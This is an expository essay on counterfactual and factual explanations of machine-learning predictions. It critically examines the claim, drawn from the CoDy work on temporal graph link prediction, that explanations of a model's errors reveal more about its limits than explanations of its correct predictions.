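# Why explanations of incorrect model predictions may reveal more about a model's limits than explanations of correct ones

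## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into a prediction, such as a photograph into the name of an animal or a patient's record into a diagnosis. Most such models are too complex for a person to follow step by step, so researchers have built explanation methods, which identify the parts of an input that a particular prediction depended on. People use these explanations to decide whether to trust a model, to contest its output and to find its faults.

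After an experiment on models that predict who will interact with whom in a network, Gomm, Qu and Färber (2025) suggest in *CoDy* that explaining a model's errors is more useful than explaining its correct predictions. When a model is wrong, an explanation may point to the input that misled it, and so to a limit of the model. When it is right, most of the evidence tends to support the answer, and no small change alters it.

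For example, a junk-mail filter correctly junks a message that reads "You are a winner! Claim your free prize", and the explanation lists the words "winner", "claim", "free" and "prize". The next day it wrongly junks a note from a primary school about a child's reading prize, and the explanation lists only "prize". The mailbox's owner learns little she did not expect from the first explanation, but from the second she can see that the filter has a fault, since it counts "prize" as a sign of fraud wherever the word appears.

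### Factual and counterfactual explanations

Suppose the filter scores each message by starting at −1 and adding 2 for each of the four words above that the message contains. It sends a message to junk if the score is 0 or more, and to the inbox otherwise. The scam scores 7 and the school note scores 1. The margin of a prediction is the distance between its score and the point where the prediction would change. That point is 0 here, so the margin is 7 for the scam and 1 for the school note.

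A prediction is correct when it matches the recorded true answer, and it is an error when it differs. (The word "recorded" matters, because records contain mistakes too.)

A factual explanation is a part of the input that is sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the prediction when kept alone. In the school note, "prize" is sufficient because −1 plus 2 is 1, which still means junk. In the scam, any one of the four words is sufficient, so that message has four one-word factual explanations.

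A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that makes the model predict something else. Deleting "prize" from the school note drops the score to −1, which sends the note to the inbox. The scam needs four deletions. Its score is 5 after the first, 3 after the second and 1 after the third, and it falls below zero only after the fourth. Overturning a prediction means changing the output, whether or not the new output is true. Deleting the scam's four words, for example, turns a correct prediction into an error. Evidence is called necessary if removing it overturns the prediction, so the scam's four words are necessary as a set, although no single one of them is.

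*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) defines a measure of each idea. The probability of sufficiency is the percentage of explanations that leave the prediction unchanged when the model receives only the explanation, and the probability of necessity is the percentage whose removal changes the prediction. The word "prize" in the school note is both sufficient and necessary, while "winner" in the scam is sufficient but not necessary.

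Counterfactual explanation owes its general form in machine learning to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, who wrote with the people on the receiving end of automated decisions in mind. Their example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and with £45,000 the lender would have made an offer. The applicant can use this without knowing anything about the inside of the model. An ideal explanation changes as little as possible, and so describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the outcome differs. To find it, Wachter and colleagues hold the model f fixed and look for a new input x′ that minimises

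λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input and y′ the output wanted. The squared term penalises a result far from y′, and d penalises a large departure from x. The search raises the weight λ until the output comes close enough to y′. What counts as a small change depends on d. They suggest adding up the changes in all variables, each divided by that variable's typical spread, because this tends to alter a few variables and leave the rest alone.

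They name Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* as their closest predecessor in machine learning. Martens and Provost removed words from web pages until a classifier no longer labelled the pages "adult". The mail filter example above uses the same method.

Wachter and colleagues also noted that a counterfactual describes only some of the dependencies behind a prediction. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would bring each predicted grade to the average. Once they restricted race to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. The changes are evidence that the network's output depended on race, which may have affected the white students'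 predictions too, even though their counterfactuals left it unchanged. The search needs a model and a target score but not a student's true grade, so it exposed a serious fault without anyone first sorting the predictions into right and wrong. This is a reason to be careful about how much credit errors deserve for revealing a model's limits.

### The model and the phenomenon

Asking why a message is junk is different from asking why a filter called it junk. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) use this distinction in *GraphFramEx*, a scheme for comparing explanation methods for graph neural networks, which take a network of linked items as input. An explanation with a phenomenon focus accounts for the true answer, regardless of what the model predicted, while one with a model focus accounts for the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct.

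When a prediction is correct, the two targets share an answer, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. The list "winner, claim, free, prize" explains why the filter caught the scam, but it is easily misread as explaining why the message is a scam. The message is a scam because there is no prize. Nobody could make this mistake with the school note, because it isn't junk and so there is no reason why it is. According to Amara and colleagues, explaining a correct prediction addresses both the phenomenon and the model, while explaining a wrong one can give insight only into the model. In their own case study, on fraudulent eBay transactions, they explained only the frauds that the model had caught, and left out the model-focus results because these were the same as the phenomenon-focus ones.

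Their necessity formula with a phenomenon focus measures whether removing the evidence changes the prediction's correctness, while the one with a model focus measures whether it changes the prediction itself. The two scores always agree for a correct prediction. For an error, they can disagree only when there are three or more possible answers, because removal can then replace one wrong answer with another. In yes-or-no tasks, changing a wrong prediction always makes it correct, so the scores agree and cannot be used to tell whether an explanation is about the phenomenon or the model.

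Even specialists confuse the two questions. Gomm and colleagues illustrate their method with a temporal graph, a network recorded as a sequence of dated events, which here are students' posts on university forums. The task is future link prediction, which means predicting whether two members of the network will interact at a given later time. Their model predicts that Student B will post on the Math 2 forum. The factual explanation is indirect: B had posted on Math 1, Student A had posted on both Math 1 and Math 2, and A and B had both posted on History 1. The counterfactual explanation consists of B's activity on Math 1, without which, they write, "the post on Math 2 would not have occurred". But deleting an event from the input can show only that the model would no longer predict the post, not what the student would have done.

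Errors are not necessarily easy to explain, even though they reflect the model alone. When Amara and colleagues separated correct from wrong predictions on five real datasets, explanation methods generally performed worse on the wrong ones. Only Saliency, which measures how sharply the output responds to small changes in each input, could still account for the model's behaviour. Their overall measure combines necessity with sufficiency, so the drop does not prove that errors were harder to overturn. It is still a reason not to assume that errors are always easier to explain.

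Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation should describe the phenomenon being predicted or the model's behavior. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power grids, compares methods with a focus on the phenomenon. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations must reflect "the model's behavior, not the oracle", because a model in real use may have learned patterns that diverge from human labels. They therefore reject benchmarks that plant a known reason in artificial data and reward methods for finding it. Their framework instead deletes connections in the order of importance that an explanation assigns, counts the deletions needed to flip the prediction, and checks whether this order weakens the output faster than a random one. Amara and colleagues had already questioned the use of planted reasons, because a network may rely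 on parts of the graph other than those its human designers had in mind.

A model can differ from the phenomenon it predicts even when its predictions are correct. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two models' outputs match a natural phenomenon perfectly, but only one model shares the phenomenon's internal structure. Accurate explanations of the two models pass the same tests, yet only the explanation of that model describes the phenomenon. A correct prediction can thus rest on a shortcut, an input feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but isn't what makes it right.

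An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used, whether or not it looks sensible to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation may miss what drove the output. Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and must rely on indirect tests. These tests rank explanations differently, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how the tests differ in construction.

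Tests of necessity and sufficiency both remove evidence, which can make their results hard to interpret. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) gave a model fragments of toxic molecules that were themselves toxic, and the model labelled them non-toxic. They attribute this to the fragments looking unlike anything in the training data. A prediction may therefore change because the deleted part mattered or because the remainder is unfamiliar, whether the original prediction was correct or incorrect.

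### Three separate claims

The view that errors repay explanation combines three claims, which need separate names because the evidence for them differs:

1. The ease claim: errors are easier to overturn than correct predictions.
2. The insight claim: explanations of errors reveal more about a model's limits than explanations of correct predictions do.
3. The bridge claim: the ease claim is a reason to believe the insight claim.

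None of these follows from another without further argument. Two more messages to the same mail filter show why. One is a short scam whose only marked word is "prize". The other is a genuine bank warning that quotes the original scam in full.

| Message | True answer | Score | Filter's prediction | Deletions needed to overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam with all four words | Junk | 7 | Junk (correct) | 4 |
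| Scam with "prize" only | Junk | 1 | Junk (correct) | 1 |
| School note | Not junk | 1 | Junk (error) | 1 |
| Bank's warning | Not junk | 7 | Junk (error) | 4 |

The model's score depends on the words in a message, not on its correct label, so errors are not necessarily easy to overturn. The claim that they are easier to overturn is about frequency. It means that, among the predictions a model makes in practice, errors rest on little evidence more often than correct predictions do, which can only be checked by counting for each model.

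The filter's prediction for the bank's warning is as hard to overturn as its prediction for the full scam, but the explanation shows that the filter doesn't distinguish making an offer from quoting one. A prediction can also be easy to overturn without revealing a limit of the filter. If the mailbox's owner accidentally filed the terse scam as wanted mail, the filter's prediction would be recorded as an error, and one deletion would overturn it, but the mistake would be in the record rather than the filter.

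The insight claim has its own difficulty. The terse scam and the school note receive the same explanation, "prize", and either one shows that a single word decides the prediction. The error also reveals that this dependence does harm, but we learn that by comparing the prediction with the true answer, while the explanation provides the cause.

Gomm and colleagues do not state the bridge claim directly. They report that errors are easier to overturn, then write, "Despite this, explaining incorrect predictions is often more insightful", because such explanations reveal misleading input features. An earlier version of the paper, *Greedy and CoDy* (Qu, Gomm and Färber, 2024), gave a different reason, that explaining errors gives insight into the model alone, without "biases associated with correct predictions". This reason is close to the distinction between model and phenomenon, and it would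 hold even if errors were harder to overturn. The later reason is closer to the bridge claim, because the later paper also attributes the ease of explaining errors to past information that the model misinterprets. A small amount of misleading evidence would then make an error both easier to explain and more insightful to explain. When there is a lot of misleading evidence, as in the bank's warning, the error is hard to overturn, but its explanation is no less useful.

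## The link prediction experiment behind the claim

The ease claim comes from tests of two neural networks that predict links in temporal graphs. Gomm and colleagues give each network a record of all events up to some moment and one candidate event, such as Student B posting on the Math 2 forum at that moment. The network returns a number. It predicts that the link will occur if the number is zero or more, and that it won't otherwise. The number works like the mail filter's score, and its distance from zero is the prediction's margin.

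An explanation is a set of past events, and it is counterfactual if deleting the whole set from the record changes the prediction. It is easy to check a given set by deleting it and running the network again, but finding one that changes the prediction is harder because the number of possible sets doubles with every event in the record.

### How CoDy searches the past

CoDy, the search method, first narrows the record to events within a few steps, in the graph, of the two members in question. The number of steps equals the number of layers in the network, since networks of this kind draw mainly on information from within that distance. CoDy then keeps the 64 most recent of these events. Because 64 events have about 18 billion billion subsets, the search can try only a tiny fraction of them.

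CoDy treats the subsets as a tree. The root represents the full record, and each branch removes one more event, so a point three levels down represents the removal of three particular events.

A policy sets the order in which the search tries removing events. Gomm and colleagues compare four policies. The random policy, a baseline, orders events by chance. The temporal policy puts the most recent events first. The spatio-temporal policy puts the events closest to the two members first and breaks ties in favor of more recent events. The event-impact policy removes each candidate event on its own, measures how much the network's score changes, and puts the events that caused the largest changes first.

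The search then runs in rounds of four steps adapted from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique for exploring trees too large to search completely.

1. Selection. CoDy walks down from the root, at each point taking the branch with the highest value of α · score + (1 − α) · exploration. The score reflects how far removals in that part of the tree have moved the prediction so far. The exploration term is larger for branches that the search has seldom visited. The authors set α to 2/3, and the policy breaks ties. The walk ends at a set of events that CoDy has not yet tried.
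2. Simulation. CoDy deletes that set from the record and runs the network again. If the original output was p and the new one is p′, the set's score is the movement from p towards the other side of zero, divided by |p|. For a predicted link this is (p − p′)/|p|, and a movement in the wrong direction scores 0. Since |p| is the margin, a score of 0.5 means that the removal covered half the distance to the turning point. A score above 1 means that it overturned the prediction.
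3. Expansion. If the prediction survived, CoDy adds new branches that each remove one further event. If the prediction changed, CoDy saves the set and goes no deeper there, because a larger set would only be a more complicated explanation.
4. Backpropagation. CoDy carries the result back up to the root. Every set along the way receives a new score, an average of its own result and those of its branches, weighted by how often the search has selected each. Parts of the tree where removals moved the prediction a long way become more attractive in the next round.

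The search stops after 300 rounds, or sooner if no sets are left to try. CoDy returns the smallest set that overturned the prediction or, if several are equally small, the one that moved the output furthest. If no set overturned the prediction, CoDy returns the one that moved the output furthest toward overturning it. That fallback set may point to relevant events, but it isn't a counterfactual explanation.

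Qu and colleagues illustrate the search with three candidate events and an original output of 3.179. CoDy first removes event 2, then a pair that includes it, then all three events. It then goes back and removes only event 1, which makes the output negative. No pair can improve on this one-event explanation, so CoDy checks the one remaining single event and stops.

The authors built a simpler method, GreeDy, for comparison. It never turns back. In each round it takes the events that the policy ranks highest, tries removing each of them, and keeps whichever removal moves the output most. In their worked example GreeDy tries three events per round (in the experiments it tries up to ten):

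| Events removed | Network's output | Share of the margin covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.854 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.996 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.816 | 0.71 |
| 2, 1 and 5 | −0.052 | 1.02 |

The network initially predicts a link, but after the third removal it narrowly predicts no link. GreeDy returns events 2, 1 and 5 as the explanation, without checking whether some other pair of events would have been enough. Such an explanation is the best set the search found, and a better one may exist.

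### What the experiment measured

Gomm and colleagues explained the predictions of two widely used networks, TGN (Temporal Graph Network) and TGAT (Temporal Graph Attention Network). They trained each network on three datasets. In UCI-Messages, 59,835 messages sent over 196 days link 1,899 students to one another. In UCI-Forums, 33,720 posts made over 165 days link students to forums. In Wikipedia, 157,474 edits made in one month link editors to articles.

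Both networks predict well. For members that appeared in training, TGN's average precision, which measures how reliably a model ranks real links above absent ones, was about 86% on Messages, 93% on Forums and 98% on Wikipedia. TGAT's was within two percentage points on each.

The experiment tested every explanation method separately on correct predictions and on errors. Besides CoDy and GreeDy, it included two methods that look for factual explanations, PGExplainer and T-GNNExplainer. It scored the explanations on six measures, three of which matter most for comparing errors with correct predictions.

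Two of these, fid+ and fid−, are the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency under new names. The first is the share of explanations whose removal changes the prediction, and the second is the share that reproduce the prediction when kept alone. A high fid− is good, despite the minus sign.

AUFSC+, the area under the fidelity-sparsity curve, also accounts for the size of explanations. Sparsity here means the number of events in an explanation divided by the number of candidate events. For each sparsity limit between 0 and 1, the curve shows the share of predictions that explanations within the limit overturn. A method that overturns 40% of predictions with tiny explanations scores close to 0.40. If it needed half of the candidate events each time, it would score 0.20.

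CoDy's explanations are tiny. With TGN and the spatio-temporal policy they contained at most about five events on average, which is why its AUFSC+ and fid+ nearly coincide. These are the results for that policy (the authors give no AUFSC+ figures for TGAT):

| Network | Dataset | AUFSC+, correct | AUFSC+, errors | fid+, correct | fid+, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN | Messages | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
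| TGN | Wikipedia | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| TGN | Forums | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| TGAT | Messages | – | – | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| TGAT | Wikipedia | – | – | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| TGAT | Forums | – | – | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Gomm and colleagues write that all explainers found necessary explanations for errors more than twice as often as for correct predictions. This claim follows a remark that the gap is especially large on Messages and Wikipedia. If it refers to TGN on those two datasets, it is almost exactly right. On Wikipedia, all ten combinations of method and policy had a fid+ more than twice as high on errors as on correct predictions. On Messages, nine did. The exception was GreeDy with the spatio-temporal policy, where fid+ was just under double, at 0.20 for correct predictions and 0.38 for errors.

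The claim that errors are overturned more often than correct predictions is wrong as a general statement. On Forums, CoDy with the spatio-temporal policy overturned correct predictions more often than errors, for both networks. With TGAT, all four CoDy policies did so, but with TGN the result depended on the policy, and the event-impact policy gave 0.40 for correct predictions and 0.41 for errors. The gap on Messages also shrinks with TGAT, where no CoDy policy overturned errors even 1.6 times as often as correct predictions, and the spatio-temporal policy overturned both about equally often. Gomm and colleagues put the TGAT results in an appendix because they closely resemble those for TGN. The methods do rank similarly on both networks, but the gap between errors and correct predictions differs.

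The TGAT results also contain an apparent copying mistake. All 32 of GreeDy's Wikipedia figures under TGAT (four policies and four measures, for correct and incorrect predictions) are identical to its TGN figures, which Qu and colleagues had already published in 2024. Two different networks are very unlikely to produce 32 results that match to two decimal places. GreeDy's apparent doubling on TGAT therefore doesn't independently support the ease claim. CoDy's Wikipedia figures differ between the networks and still show a clear gap.

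CoDy needed fewer runs of the network to explain errors than correct predictions, a second sign that errors were easier to overturn. With TGN and the spatio-temporal policy, it averaged 288 runs per correct prediction and 245 per error on Messages, 285 and 236 on Wikipedia, and 261 and 256 on Forums. The difference is again large on Messages and Wikipedia and slight on Forums. A search can end early when a single event overturns the prediction, because CoDy then has no reason to try larger sets.

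The ease claim holds for Wikipedia with both networks and for Messages with one, but it fails for Forums. The paper doesn't report error bars or the number of predictions explained in each group, so readers can't tell which of the smaller differences are due to chance. Failing to overturn a prediction within 300 rounds also doesn't prove that it can't be overturned.

The spatio-temporal policy generally did best on correct predictions, while the event-impact policy did best on errors, by 0.01 to 0.04 in AUFSC+ with TGN. Gomm and colleagues take this as a hint that nearby, recent events matter somewhat less when the network is wrong. This small difference is one of the paper's few results on how the evidence behind an error differs from the evidence behind a correct prediction.

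### From ease to insight

The paper attributes the gap to how hard the search is in each case. According to the paper, when the network is wrong, it has usually misinterpreted some past information, and the search only has to find that information. When the network is right, the search has to delete good evidence until the network gets the prediction wrong, which is difficult if most of the record supports the same prediction.

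They still prefer explanations of errors, partly because these reveal misleading inputs. Such explanations also show more clearly how the model decides, including its possible biases. Developers can use them to find specific ways to improve the model and make it more robust where it is vulnerable.

The experiment has numbers for only the first paragraph of this argument, not the second. A high fid+ means that a search often found events whose removal changed the output, but it doesn't measure whether anyone learned about the network from those events. The paper includes no user study, though it lists one as future work. It also doesn't test whether explanations of a network's errors would reveal a fault planted there on purpose, or discuss any particular error and what its explanation revealed. Its one example from the forums is Student B's predicted post on Math 2, and it doesn't report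 whether B went on to post.

On their conference slide, Gomm and colleagues credit CoDy with concise, necessary and sufficient explanations, "especially for incorrect predictions where it reveals model limitations". They measured the quality of the explanations but not whether these reveal model limitations, and evidence for the first claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the second.

The change of wording between 2024 and 2025 supports the same conclusion. In the preprint, Qu and colleagues called explanations of errors "arguably more insightful". The 2025 paper calls them "often more insightful" and replaces the preprint's point about bias with the new reasons. Yet the TGN figures for fid+ are the same in both papers, so the new reasons did not come from new measurements of TGN's errors. Nobody has counted how often explanations of errors are more insightful.

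The preprint's reason follows from the distinction between model and phenomenon, so it needs no experiment, but it doesn't establish how much one learns about the model. The later reasons depend on what the deleted events are like, and on the assumption that if removing an event corrects an error, the network had misinterpreted that event.

That assumption can fail. Suppose students who have just posted on one forum rarely post on another within the hour, and a network has learned this pattern. One evening a student does post on both. The network predicts no second post, and deleting the first post from the record corrects the prediction. In that sense the first post misled the network, but relying on it was reasonable because the pattern holds on most evenings, and a developer who "fixed" the network would make it worse. The explanation of the error looks the same whether the network has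 learned a bad rule or applied a good one to an exception. To tell these apart, the developer needs to know how often the same rule gives the right answer, which requires looking at correct predictions too.

She also needs to know which predictions are errors. Gomm and colleagues recommend the spatio-temporal policy for practical use where true answers are unavailable, because it does best on correct predictions, which are the most common. The true answer for a future link eventually becomes known, so she can identify errors afterwards, but not when somebody has to decide whether to trust the prediction.

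### Errors, or predictions of no link?

A yes-or-no link prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Network predicts a link | Network predicts no link |
|---|---|---|
| The link occurred | Correct | Error (a miss) |
| The link did not occur | Error (a false alarm) | Correct |

If the experiment explained only predictions about links that really occurred, it covers just the top row. Every correct prediction in it is then a prediction of a link, and every error is a prediction of no link. Any difference between the explanations of correct and incorrect predictions could come from the model being wrong or from it having predicted "no link".

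The formulas make it likely, but not certain, that all explained events were real links. Gomm and colleagues define an explanation by removing the explained event from the recorded graph before choosing past events, which presupposes that it was in the graph. Qu and colleagues define the success rate as an average over events in the graph. But the preprint also calls the explained events "possible future links", which could include links that never occurred. Gomm and colleagues' public code has separate scripts for correct and incorrect predictions, but its instructions don't specify how to choose the events.

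The fid− results make it even more likely. CoDy's fid− on errors was between 0.86 and 0.98 with TGN, and between 0.95 and 1.00 with TGAT. Taken at face value, these scores mean that nearly every explanation of an error was enough to reproduce the error. Qu and colleagues suggested that counterfactual explanations of wrong predictions "inherently possess a high degree of sufficiency".

GreeDy's random policy gives a reason to doubt this. Its explanations of TGN's errors averaged little more than one event out of 64, and deleting those events changed the prediction in at most 11% of cases, so they were mostly irrelevant to it. Yet when TGN received only those events, it repeated its wrong prediction in 97% of cases on Messages, 99% on Forums and 93% on Wikipedia. For correct predictions, the same policy's figures were 34%, 28% and 57%.

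It seems unlikely that an event chosen almost at random could be a sufficient reason for nearly every error. If the errors are predictions of no link, the high fid− has a simple explanation. A network given an almost empty record has little evidence for a link, so it predicts none, which matches its original prediction whichever event remains. The high fid− would then result from the answer being "no link" and would not show why the network was wrong.

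The same confusion affects fid+, although its direction is less obvious. On Messages and Wikipedia, misses were easier to overturn than correctly predicted links, even though deleting past activity might be expected to remove a predicted link more easily than it creates a new one. This supports the claim, because it means that some past events were counting against a link that did occur. But the networks' misses may also score close to zero while their correct predictions score far above it, in which case a small change in score might be enough to overturn a miss.

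An experiment that used the bottom row of the table could separate these possibilities. If correct predictions of no link were as easy to overturn as misses, the ease would come from the answer "no link" rather than from the error. If false alarms were easier to overturn than correctly predicted links, that would support the paper's account, since both groups share the same answer. The test could use existing predictions, because calculating average precision already requires the networks to score absent links.

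The missing row also matters for the insight claim. In a false alarm, as with the school note in the junk folder, something in the input triggered the prediction, and removing it shows what it was. A miss can instead occur because the record contained too little evidence for the link. If a student who has never written to anyone sends a first message, no deletion will make the network predict it.

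CoDy can delete events but cannot add them, change their features or shift their dates, which Gomm and colleagues leave to future work. With TGN and the spatio-temporal policy, CoDy failed to overturn 59% of errors on Messages, 64% on Forums and 47% on Wikipedia, and returned a fallback set in those cases. A longer search may have overturned some of these errors, but others may have had no misleading event to find.

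### Overturning an error without correcting it

Gomm and colleagues ask the model about one candidate link at a time, so each answer has only one alternative, and overturning a wrong answer corrects it. Another use of a temporal graph is to predict whom a member will interact with next. The model then scores every candidate and predicts the highest-scoring one. Overturning a wrong prediction in this setting may only replace it with another wrong candidate.

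Like CoDy, several later methods aim to change the original prediction. CTM-Explainer, by Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), chooses a fixed number of events to delete from the record or invent and add to it. It learns through trial and reward which changes most reduce the network's confidence in its original answer. *Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* (2026) introduces TemGX, which looks for the parts of a graph's history responsible for an output, considering their age and their place in the network. Both methods try to explain the model's output whether or not it is correct, so neither is built around the distinction that Gomm and colleagues draw.

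In *From Explanations to Interventions*, which appeared in September 2026, Yu and Ha choose an alternative answer in advance, called the foil, and look for changes to past events that would make a model rank it first. Their method uses models that record which rules and past events produced each score, and it works out from these records which events to delete, insert, redirect to another member or move in time. It tries at most two edits together and reruns the model to check the result. On four datasets of online activity, it moved the foil to first place in 31% to 77% of cases. Yu and Ha break these results down by dataset and by the foil's original rank, but not by whether the original prediction was correct.

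They also tested how often a particular alternative becomes the model's first choice when the deletions aren't chosen to promote it. They deleted events that supported the first choice, without considering the other candidates, and recorded which candidate replaced it. On the records of online activity, the original second choice took over in 44.3% of cases, the fifth in 3.6% and the tenth in 1.4%. On two sets of political event records, the second choice took over in 91.8% of cases, and the fifth and tenth never did.

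When a model is wrong, it often ranks the true answer well below second. Yu and Ha took 100 queries from each of the four activity records and checked where the model ranked the true answer whenever its prediction was wrong. The median rank ranged from 3 to 159 across the records. Where the median is 159, overturning a wrong answer will almost always produce another wrong answer. The explanation still identifies what supported the wrong answer, but it doesn't show why the model ranked the right one lower.

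Deletion alone is also a weak way to make the model give a chosen answer. In a separate test on the activity records, a single deletion brought the second-ranked candidate to the top in 19.3% of cases and the fifth-ranked in 2.6%. When Yu and Ha allowed any one of their four kinds of edit, the figures rose to 43.5% and 12.6%. But an edit that invents an event may invent one that could never have happened. When they kept only edits whose new links had some precedent in the record, about a third of the successes across all six datasets remained.

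In one of their cases, the error didn't come from misleading evidence. In the record for 28 September 2018, Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, consulted Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister. TLogic, a model that predicts political events from learned rules, ranked South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, first and Netanyahu ninth. Yu and Ha set Netanyahu as the foil and found that one change put him first. Moving an earlier record, in which he expressed a wish to meet al-Sisi, from 24 to 27 September raised his score from 0.286 to 0.738.

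He stayed ninth when the record was moved to 25 or 26 September. The evidence for the right answer was already in the input, but the model gave it too little weight unless it was only one day old. A search for events to delete might have found what supported Moon, but it would have missed this dependence on timing, which is more useful to know about the model.

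## Why agreeing evidence makes a prediction hard to overturn

Gomm and colleagues think correct predictions are harder to overturn because most of the record supports them. A model small enough to work through by hand shows when this reasoning holds.

The model gives each past event a fixed weight, adds up the weights, and predicts a link if the total is zero or more. Deleting an event takes its weight out of the total. Here are two records of ten events each:

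| Record | Weights | Total | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Eight events at +1, two at −1 | +6 | Link | Link (correct) |
| Narrow | One event at +5, nine at −0.5 | +0.5 | Link | No link (error) |

In the broad record, deleting a supporting event lowers the total by 1, and deleting an opposing event raises it. After six supporting events are deleted, the total is 0 and the model still predicts a link. Deleting a seventh brings the total to −1, so overturning this correct prediction takes seven deletions.

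Overturning the prediction for the narrow record takes only one deletion, because removing its +5 event leaves a total of −4.5. The deleted event is also the one that misled the model, since the other nine pointed to the right answer. This is the kind of error Gomm and colleagues have in mind.

### Why each separate reason costs a deletion

The difference between one deletion and seven follows from a general rule. A set of events guarantees a prediction if the prediction stays the same as long as the whole set remains in the record, whatever else someone deletes. Overturning the prediction therefore requires deleting at least one event from every guaranteeing set. If a record contains k guaranteeing sets and no two share an event, each deletion can break only one of them, so overturning the prediction takes at least k deletions.

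In the broad record, any two supporting events guarantee the prediction, since at worst they face the two opposing events and the total is 0. Overturning it therefore requires deleting at least seven of the eight supporting events, so that no two remain. The rule gives a minimum of four because it uses only four separate pairs. The eight events form 28 pairs if overlapping ones are included, and the deletions must break all of them.

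In the narrow record, the +5 event guarantees the prediction by itself, because the nine opposing events can subtract only 4.5 in total. Without it, the remaining events don't guarantee the prediction.

A guarantee is stricter than a factual explanation, which only has to reproduce the prediction when kept alone. Each supporting event in the broad record is a factual explanation, since a lone +1 still means a link. But it is not a guarantee, because the two opposing events would outweigh it if they stayed. Counting factual explanations would suggest that overturning the prediction takes eight deletions, when seven are enough. The two counts agree for the scam message in the mail filter example because no word counts against junk, so each of the four suspicious words is a guarantee.

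Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove a stronger result. They call a guaranteeing set an abductive explanation if removing any member would break the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a set of input values that allows a different prediction when those values are free to vary, again with no unnecessary members. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. They prove that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa. They derive this from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

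The broad record has eight supporting events. Its abductive explanations are the 28 possible pairs of these events, and its contrastive explanations are the eight possible sets of seven. Each complete list can be derived from the other. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, a 2023 paper that relies on the same theorem, also defines a weak contrastive explanation, a set that permits a different prediction but may include unnecessary members. GreeDy can return such a set.

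An example from Ignatiev and colleagues shows how easy it is to miss a redundant reason. A small decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skips" for long items and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "reads" for all other short items. For a short item by a known author that starts a new thread, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new" as the only abductive explanation. But "short and by a known author" also guarantees the prediction, since the tree predicts "skips" for a short item only when the author is unknown. The theorem shows that an explanation is missing, because if "short and new" were the only guarantee, turning the item into a follow-up would change the prediction, and it doesn't.

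### Causes that hide each other

Philosophers of causation call this problem overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. According to the counterfactual theory that David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither rock. Yet it seems absurd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

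Mueller writes about research that switches off parts of a neural network one at a time to see which matter, but the argument also applies to deleting parts of an input. If a developer deletes the broad record's events one at a time, the prediction never changes. She could conclude that none of the events matters, although eight of them support the prediction. Mueller argues that finding redundant causes probably requires searching over sets of parts.

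Mueller objects to missing a few causes in exchange for a quick search, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A method that misses redundant causes would then hide those kinds in particular. The same objection applies to comparing errors with correct predictions. If correct predictions have more redundant support, a search for counterfactuals will more often find nothing for them. Correct predictions would then look less informative because of the method, even if there were just as much to learn from them.

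Mueller also notes that when several parts of a network cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each can be measured on its own. This is true of the broad record, where a single deletion lowers the total from 6 to 5 but leaves the prediction unchanged. A search that tracks the total, as CoDy does, can therefore detect progress that the prediction alone doesn't show.

A neuron's influence is hard to detect when the response it contributes to levels off. In another of Mueller's examples, either of two neurons is enough to push a third close to its maximum. Removing one of them barely affects the third, so even a search that measures the third neuron's activation finds almost no evidence that the removed neuron matters.

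### What the search can afford

CoDy tries at most 300 deletions, but its 64 candidate events allow far more than that:

| Events deleted together | Possible sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 41,664 |
| 7 | 621,216,192 |

CoDy has enough rounds to try every event on its own, and then about an eighth of the pairs. Suppose the ten events of the broad record are mixed with 54 others whose weight is zero. Only eight of the 621 million possible sets of seven events then overturn the prediction. Trying 300 of these sets at random would give about one chance in 259,000 of finding one that overturns the prediction. If the narrow record's events were mixed with 54 irrelevant ones in the same way, trying each event once would find the +5 event.

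In this model, however, a search could do better than guess. It could delete each of the 64 events separately, measure how far the total moves, and then delete events in order of their effect. This would overturn the broad record's prediction after about 70 runs. So when effects add up, agreeing evidence requires more deletions, but they are hardly any harder to find. The huge number of sets becomes a serious obstacle when the effect of one deletion depends on which other events are missing, as it can in networks like TGN and TGAT.

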